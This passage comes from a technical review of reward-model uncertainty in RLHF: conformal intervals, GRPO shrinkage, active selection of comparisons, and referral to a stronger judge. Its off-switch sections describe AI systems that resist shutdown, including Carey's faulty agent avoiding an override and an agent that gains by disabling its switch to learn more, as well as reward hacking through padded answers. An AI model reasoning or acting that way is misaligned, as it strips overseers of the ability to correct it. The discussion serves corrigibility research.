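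For each response in a calibration set, the method counts how many adjacent bins it needs to cover the actual rating, using the narrowest run of bins each time. With 99 calibration responses and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest count and uses that many bins for every new response. If a new response comes from the same source as the other 99, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and the interval contains the rating. Poor quantile estimates make the intervals wider, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

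The guarantee covers only the average over all responses. It would still hold if the intervals covered 95% of ratings for the nine tenths of responses that are ordinary and only 45% for the rest. Guaranteeing coverage for each kind of response requires more assumptions, including that the quantile estimates become exact as data accumulate and that ratings cluster around a single peak.

The new responses must be exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that their order carries no information. Training the policy breaks this condition, and so does best-of-n selection from an unchanged policy, which picks responses for their high scores. The interval also covers the rating a person would give, including any bias or disagreement among raters, so more data won't necessarily narrow it.

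The method uses its intervals in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the paper's example, a good response scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, with an average of 9. GRPO then discourages the good response and strongly encourages the padded one. To reduce such errors, the method multiplies each response's difference from the average by

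s²/(s² + vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the noise variance implied by the response's interval and s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise. This is the same factor as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. The method therefore shrinks uncertain rewards towards the average of the group, and unlike a pessimistic rule it raises an uncertain reward that is below average.

The printed conversion from intervals to variances contains an error. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645, so the noise variance comes out four times too large. If the true signal and noise variances are both 1, the group's variance is 2 and the estimated noise variance is 4. The method would then set s² to almost zero and learn almost nothing from the group.

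The experiments did not train a policy on an uncertain reward. They tested whether predicted ratings with narrow intervals are accurate, by computing the share of variance explained (R²) among the most certain half of responses. The method scored 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 for the best of the other methods. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but its limitations section leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

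### Good responses that a penalty rejects

Pessimism can lead to the rejection of good responses along with bad ones when the data do not support them. With β = 0.05, the tied formula of Hahami and colleagues subtracts ten times the variance, so an unfamiliar response with a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 2.5 points. That penalty would reduce it to a tie with a well-understood response that it is expected to beat in 92% of comparisons. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues' method similarly ranked an idle policy above an excellent one when it used a lower bound.

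Yu and colleagues object that methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen responses close to the starting policy discourage every unusual response, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. The same objection applies to caution about uncertain rewards when an unusual response is good, such as a correct proof by a method the policy rarely uses.

A penalty based on a posterior has the advantage that it falls when raters compare a few responses of the unfamiliar kind, because the variance shrinks. The policy can then favor good responses of that kind. But a pessimistic policy rarely produces them, so raters may never see any, and the penalty stays in place. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that algorithms which can still collect data instead add a bonus for uncertainty, in order to explore. Developers who still have access to raters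 can apply a bonus when they choose which responses to show raters and a penalty when they choose which to give users.

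## Deciding what to ask people and when to defer to them

Labels are expensive, so developers who can still ask raters have to choose which comparisons to pay for.

### The value of a question

The expected information gain of a comparison is the mutual information between the rater's answer and the reward function, which is the epistemic part of the answer's entropy:

gain = H(p̄) − E_θ[H(p_θ)], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

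Here p_θ is the chance that the first response wins under one reward function, and p̄ is the posterior average of that chance.

A simpler rule is to pick the pair for which p_θ has the largest variance across the posterior. The table compares the two measures for four pairs. For the last three, the posterior gives equal probability to two values of p_θ.

| Possible chances that the first response wins | Entropy of the answer (nats) | Variance of the chance | Information gain (nats) |
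|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 or 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 or 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 or 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

The answers for the first three pairs are equally hard to predict, but asking about the first pair gives no information about the reward function. Every plausible reward function gives each answer a 50% chance, so neither answer is evidence for one function over another. Selecting pairs by how close their predicted probabilities are to 50% would rank this pair equally with the second, which is the most informative of the four.

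Variance and information gain rank the last two pairs differently. When the spread is small, the gain is roughly Var(p_θ)/(2p̄(1 − p̄)), so it gives extra weight to lopsided pairs, where an upset would be very informative. This makes the gain more sensitive than variance to errors in the model of the rater. If raters click at random in 10% of comparisons, an upset is weaker evidence, and the gain for the last pair falls from 0.054 to 0.029.

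### Information that helps the policy

Neither measure accounts for whether the answer will affect which response the policy gives. Suppose a policy proposes four responses. A and B are good: one has a reward of 0.5 and the other −0.5, and either is equally likely to be the better one under the posterior. C and D are poor, with rewards of −3.5 and −6.5, again in an unknown order. The gap between C and D is larger, so their comparison has about four times the variance and more than four times the information gain. But the policy would use neither of them, so the answer cannot improve its choice unless C and D share features with better responses. Asking about A and B raises the expected reward of the chosen response from 0 to 0.23, because the response the person prefers is the better one 73% of the time.

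Double Thompson sampling would select A and B for people to compare. It draws one reward function from the posterior and takes the response that scores highest under it, then keeps drawing until a different response scores highest. A response therefore tends to appear in a question only if it has some chance of being the best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared these rules in 2024. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 responses, and each rule picked two of them for a simulated rater. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, possibly because it kept picking responses that the rater's earlier answers had already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random choice achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule that used no uncertainty estimates.

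A method can also identify the right uncertainty but choose comparisons that don't reduce it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies algorithms that favour responses whose advantage over a reference might be large. In one example, the reference response has a true reward of 1 and two others have rewards of 0. The algorithm favours the other two because their rewards relative to the reference are uncertain. But it draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, so raters keep comparing the two poor responses with each other and never with the reference.

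Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays well below the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest possible reward. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.05, that is about 243 million rounds. Comparing every new response with a fixed, poor reference doesn't solve the problem either, because the new response nearly always wins. Their algorithm compares a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy.

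Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to policy training instead. The bonus depends on how well past comparisons cover the difference between two responses' features, much like the error bar of a Laplace head. In the version they run, the bonus enters through a sigmoid, which is steepest at zero, so it has the most effect on uncertain responses that the policy has already started to avoid. This suits their aim of keeping a policy from dropping a kind of response based on little evidence.

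### Exploration with a 9-billion-parameter policy

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the largest saving in labels so far. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and their prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other common tasks. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses. The reward model's 100 heads predicted the outcome of every pair, and the pair with the largest variance in these predictions went to the rater. After each batch of 64 answers, the program updated the reward model and the policy.

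With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that ordinary offline training achieved with 200,000. Both win rates are against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

Uncertainty accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues tested four variants.

| Variant | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the labels are in |
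| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | Random | From scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two at random from 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Largest variance among 16 | After every 64 labels |

The tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of learning from the policy's latest responses. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimates almost completely. Those rows also differ in the shape of the reward model's main head, but the larger head did not improve the other variants. All three alternatives clearly beat offline training, and the information-directed variant improved most. The paper plots the difference between the last two variants but does not convert it into a number of labels saved.

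Online training also needed a separate fix, because earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy learns from a signal of p − 0.5, where p is the predicted chance that a response beats the other one in its pair, so the two responses' signals add up to zero. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge". The tenfold saving depends on this fix, although it is unrelated to uncertainty.

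The paper also projects that one million labels would do the work of a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted the win rates of the offline and information-directed variants after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

and extended the curves well beyond the data. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win 100% of comparisons, whereas the win rates in the 2024 study appeared to level off.

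The experiment simulated human raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The simulator drew each choice at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the method's assumption about how raters choose was exactly right, which it would not be with real raters. The same simulator also graded the policies, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning the simulator's biases.

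### Why this worked when earlier ensembles did not

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble chose comparisons no better than chance because its members shared one pretrained model. The later results make this explanation less likely, since Dwaracherla and colleagues saved many labels with just ten small heads on one frozen backbone. They also kept the policy fixed, so saving labels doesn't require continual policy updates.

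Simulated raters are not a sufficient explanation. Gleave and Irving also tried simulated labels, and disagreement was still only weakly related to error.

Two differences remain plausible explanations. The later ensembles use random priors, which keep their members' predictions from converging where data are scarce. The later methods also choose from many more pairs, 4,950 per prompt in the 2024 study and 120 in the 2026 one, compared with Gleave and Irving's 16.

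The larger choice may help because responses that one policy gives to one prompt are often nearly identical, so a random pair often wastes a label. For a question about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, the pair with the lowest variance consisted of two almost identical sentences, while the pair with the highest variance supported the same conclusion with different arguments. As in the earlier sentiment example, the heads were untrained, so this distinction came from the backbone's features alone. Choosing the two responses with the most different features might give much of the benefit, but none of the four variants in the 2026 study tests this.

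Returning to the variance rule may also make sense, even though double Thompson sampling had beaten it. When the policy keeps improving, all 16 candidates come from a fairly good policy, so fewer questions are wasted on poor responses.

### The off-switch game

A person who stops a system also gives it information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a system that tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. The system can take an action at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

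Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Asking is therefore better if e is below 0.4. The threshold falls as the system becomes more confident.

| System's probability that the action is good | Value of acting, by its own estimate | Value of asking | Asking is better if e is below |
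|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

In each row, the threshold is the system's own chance of being wrong. The system should ask whenever the person's chance of being wrong is lower.

This makes overconfidence harmful. Suppose the correct probability is 0.6 but the system puts it at 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The system acts without asking and gets 2 on average, instead of the 5.5 it would have got by asking. Underconfidence does less harm in this example. If the correct probability is 0.99 and the system puts it at 0.6, it asks and gets 9.4 on average instead of 9.8. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against deliberately exaggerating the uncertainty. In their simulations, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness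 more when it had more actions to choose from.

They prove that a system never loses by asking a person who makes no mistakes, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For people who do make mistakes, they give the system a Gaussian belief about the action's value, with mean μ and variance σ². Asking then beats the better of the other two options by

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction).

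Here π is the probability that the person allows an action of a given value, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the value. A correction is a decision that goes against the system's best guess. The first term is the benefit from corrections tending to be right, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random.

For example, suppose the system's belief about an action's value U has mean 1, and the person allows the action with probability σ(U), where σ is the sigmoid. Asking gains about 0.21 if the belief's standard deviation is 2, but loses about 0.23 if it is 0.5.

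A system is sometimes right to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether relying on the system's own judgement in this way is desirable or a flaw.

Private information can weaken a system's incentive to ask a person, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If the system has seen evidence that an action is safe and the person has not, it may expect the person to refuse because they lack that evidence.

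### When the system's model excludes the truth

These results assume that the system's posterior is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error makes this assumption false. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A correctly programmed system can learn θ from the person's instructions, but in 10% of cases a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

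The faulty system is uncertain about θ and updates on the person's instructions, but it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so it ranks that action above the safe one after any update. A shutdown command is evidence about θ, but no value of θ would make the system rank stopping above the risky action. With probability 0.05, the error occurs and θ is 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5, which is enough to make the average negative whatever the person does.

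A shutdown mechanism that bypasses the system's reasoning raises the average to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it takes the risky one. This works only if the system cannot avoid the situations in which the mechanism operates. The faulty system will avoid them if it can, because it still expects to gain from continuing. Carey therefore recommends a small override module with code that engineers can verify, together with a system that has no incentive to remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate reward heads in a strict order of priority, so that the safety heads rule out some actions before the task reward counts.

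A Bayesian reward model can end up in a similar position without a programming error. In the earlier length example, 10,000 comparisons led the model to estimate the reward for 100 extra words at 0.50 instead of 0, so an answer with 1,000 unnecessary words scored 5 points too high. If a person now rejects that answer in favour of an otherwise identical short one, and the system treats this as one more comparison, the estimate falls from 0.500 to about 0.496. The long answer still scores almost 5 points too high, so the system has in effect treated the objection as noise.

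### When the system has learned all it can

Even if a system has a good model of the person, its incentive to defer may not last. The essay *updated deference* argues that uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept shutdown only while people know something about its goal that it does not. The system may do better by learning this from observing people and then pursuing the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

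In the off-switch game example, asking a person who errs 5% of the time has an expected value of 5.5. If the system could instead disable the switch, observe people until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide, the expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model has this limitation because it treats the person's decision as the only source of information.

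Learning more is harmless if the system ends up with the right goal, but dangerous if it learns everything it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a system that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it should conclude that they don't want those. It could then let people take over, but it does better by its own standard if it finds out which of the other two products they want and fills the world with it.

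The same article includes replies by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and answers by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection. Russell replies that a system could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability. He says that if its final estimate were wrong by only 0.1%, people would still get nearly everything they wanted. He adds that continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the system should propose it and let people refuse.

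Yudkowsky answers that the system stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people can now write down to end up far from human values. Even a perfect rule would not make the system accept correction, though the system would not need any.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main point of disagreement is whether the system can end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that they cannot correct. The length example supports Yudkowsky on this point, though it does not show that the resulting errors would be catastrophic. The prior in that example allowed the true value of 0, but the posterior still settled on 0.5 because the likelihood treated a bias as a preference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, likewise argues that a system might not learn people's actual preferences, and adds that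 it might not value learning in the first place.

The off-switch arguments apply to systems that choose their own actions by maximising expected reward under a posterior, not to an ordinary reward model, which only scores text.

### Referring uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A more modest form of deference is already practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that a cheap AI judge seek further guidance when it is unsure, but notes that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates uncertainty from the reward model's features.

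The reward model is based on Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on 6,766 human comparisons. It takes both responses as input together and predicts the difference in reward directly, which avoids the arbitrary offset in single scores. Its final layer approximates a Gaussian process whose variance v grows with distance from the training data, much as in a Laplace head. The uncertainty is u = √(1 + λv), where λ is a scaling constant. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers.

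Xu and colleagues deliberately ignore aleatoric uncertainty because a stronger judge adds little when people would split evenly on a pair. The table shows percentage accuracy when the judge receives the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random pairs.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs referred | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
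| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, referring the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieves 86% of the improvement the judge could provide, compared with 36% for random referral. Uncertain pairs take the judge longer than the same number of random pairs. At equal running time, about 540 seconds, referral by uncertainty still scores higher, at 90.6% compared with 89.1%.

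The benefit was smaller when the team used the system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without referrals, 28.5% with 17.5% of pairs referred at random and 29.8% with 18.3% referred by uncertainty. Referring 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, worse than no referral, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The system may also add some distortion because it converts a verdict for one response into a preference probability close to 1, even if the judge only slightly preferred that response. A probability of 0.99, for example, would imply a reward gap of 4.6.

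The judge's verdicts affect only the current training step. The reward model does not learn from them, so it will be just as uncertain about the next similar pair. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

Referring only the pairs the reward model is uncertain about cannot catch its confident mistakes. On RewardBench's safety questions, referring the most uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while referring random pairs raised it to 91.6%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style, accuracy reached 65.3% with 44.1% of all pairs referred, but the judge alone scored 78.9%. Also sending the judge a small random sample of the confident pairs would catch some of these errors and let developers estimate how many remain.
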